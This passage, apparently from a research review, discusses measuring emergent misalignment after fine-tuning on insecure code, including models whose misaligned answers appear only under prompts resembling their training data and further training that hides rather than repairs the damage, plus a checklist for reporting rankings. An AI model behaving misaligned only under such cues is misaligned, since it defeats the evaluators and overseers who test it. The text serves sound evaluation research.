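The choice of test questions has a large effect on the measured rate. Schreiber and Goldstein note that in the original insecure-code study, eight questions selected for their interesting results gave a rate of 20%, while 48 questions fixed in advance gave 6%. Comparing one category's result on the first set with another's on the second could therefore show a threefold difference even if the two categories were equally harmful. Even with the same models and judges, the usual eight questions and EMERGE's broader test ranked about a fifth of dataset pairs in opposite orders.

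### Models that pass the usual tests

Some models misbehave only when a prompt resembles their training data. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on a mixture with 90% insecure code. The model gave misaligned answers to the usual questions at most 2.1% of the time, but 43.3% of the time when a system prompt told it to answer as a Python string. This gap was even wider than in GPT-4o. A mixture with only 5% insecure code still produced some of this prompt-dependent misalignment.

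Further training on good data can hide the damage without fully repairing it. The same researchers trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 harmless conversations. The model then gave almost no misaligned answers to the usual questions and did about as well as the original on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness. With the Python prompt, 0.41% of its answers were still misaligned. Those answers came from only two of the eight questions, so the average understates the rate on those two.

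Averages can also mislead by hiding different trends on individual questions. GPT-4o's overall rate under the Python prompt rose with the share of insecure code, but on some questions the rate peaked at an intermediate share and then fell. Dubiński and colleagues checked this by training six models at each of three shares, and the fall was too large to be chance.

A ranking based only on ordinary questions could make data with a distinctive format, such as malware code, look safer than it is. But testing each model only with cues from its own training data would also skew the ranking, since some cues may provoke bad answers from any model. A fair test would give every cue to every model, including the original and those trained on harmless control data.

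### What to disclose with a ranking

Gupta and colleagues offer a checklist for research on misalignment, and Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always reporting perplexity, a measure of how unnatural a model's text looks to another language model. Readers of a ranking of data categories need the following information:

- **Every run's score.** An average can hide one unusual seed. The scores should include the original model's, and the report should give the dataset sizes, learning rate, number of steps and rule for stopping.
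- **The test requests.** Readers need to know who chose them, whether this was before or after seeing results, and how many are variations on the same request.
- **The scoring rule.** This includes the judge's version and instructions, the temperature, the threshold, and the treatment of refusals, code and incoherent answers. The judge's agreement with people should appear separately for each category, because a judge that is reliable on advice may be unreliable on code.
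- **Ability and coherence after training.** Domingues and colleagues flag any model that loses more than 5 points of ability while becoming more misaligned.
- **Results with cues from the training data**, alongside those from ordinary questions.
- **The number of comparisons**, including any that the researchers made and left out, with a confidence interval for each gap between categories.

Categories that the experiment can't separate should share a rank. A shared rank doesn't prove that they are equally harmful, since an experiment with few runs will fail to separate almost any categories. To claim that two categories do the same damage, researchers should decide in advance the largest gap they would consider unimportant, say 2 points, and then show that the whole confidence interval for the gap lies within that limit in either direction.

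Researchers should also publish the models' answers where they are safe to release. Gupta and colleagues could test the effect of the threshold on the legal data only because they had another team's answers to re-score. A researcher could apply one judge and one threshold to the answers from several studies, which costs far less than retraining the models.
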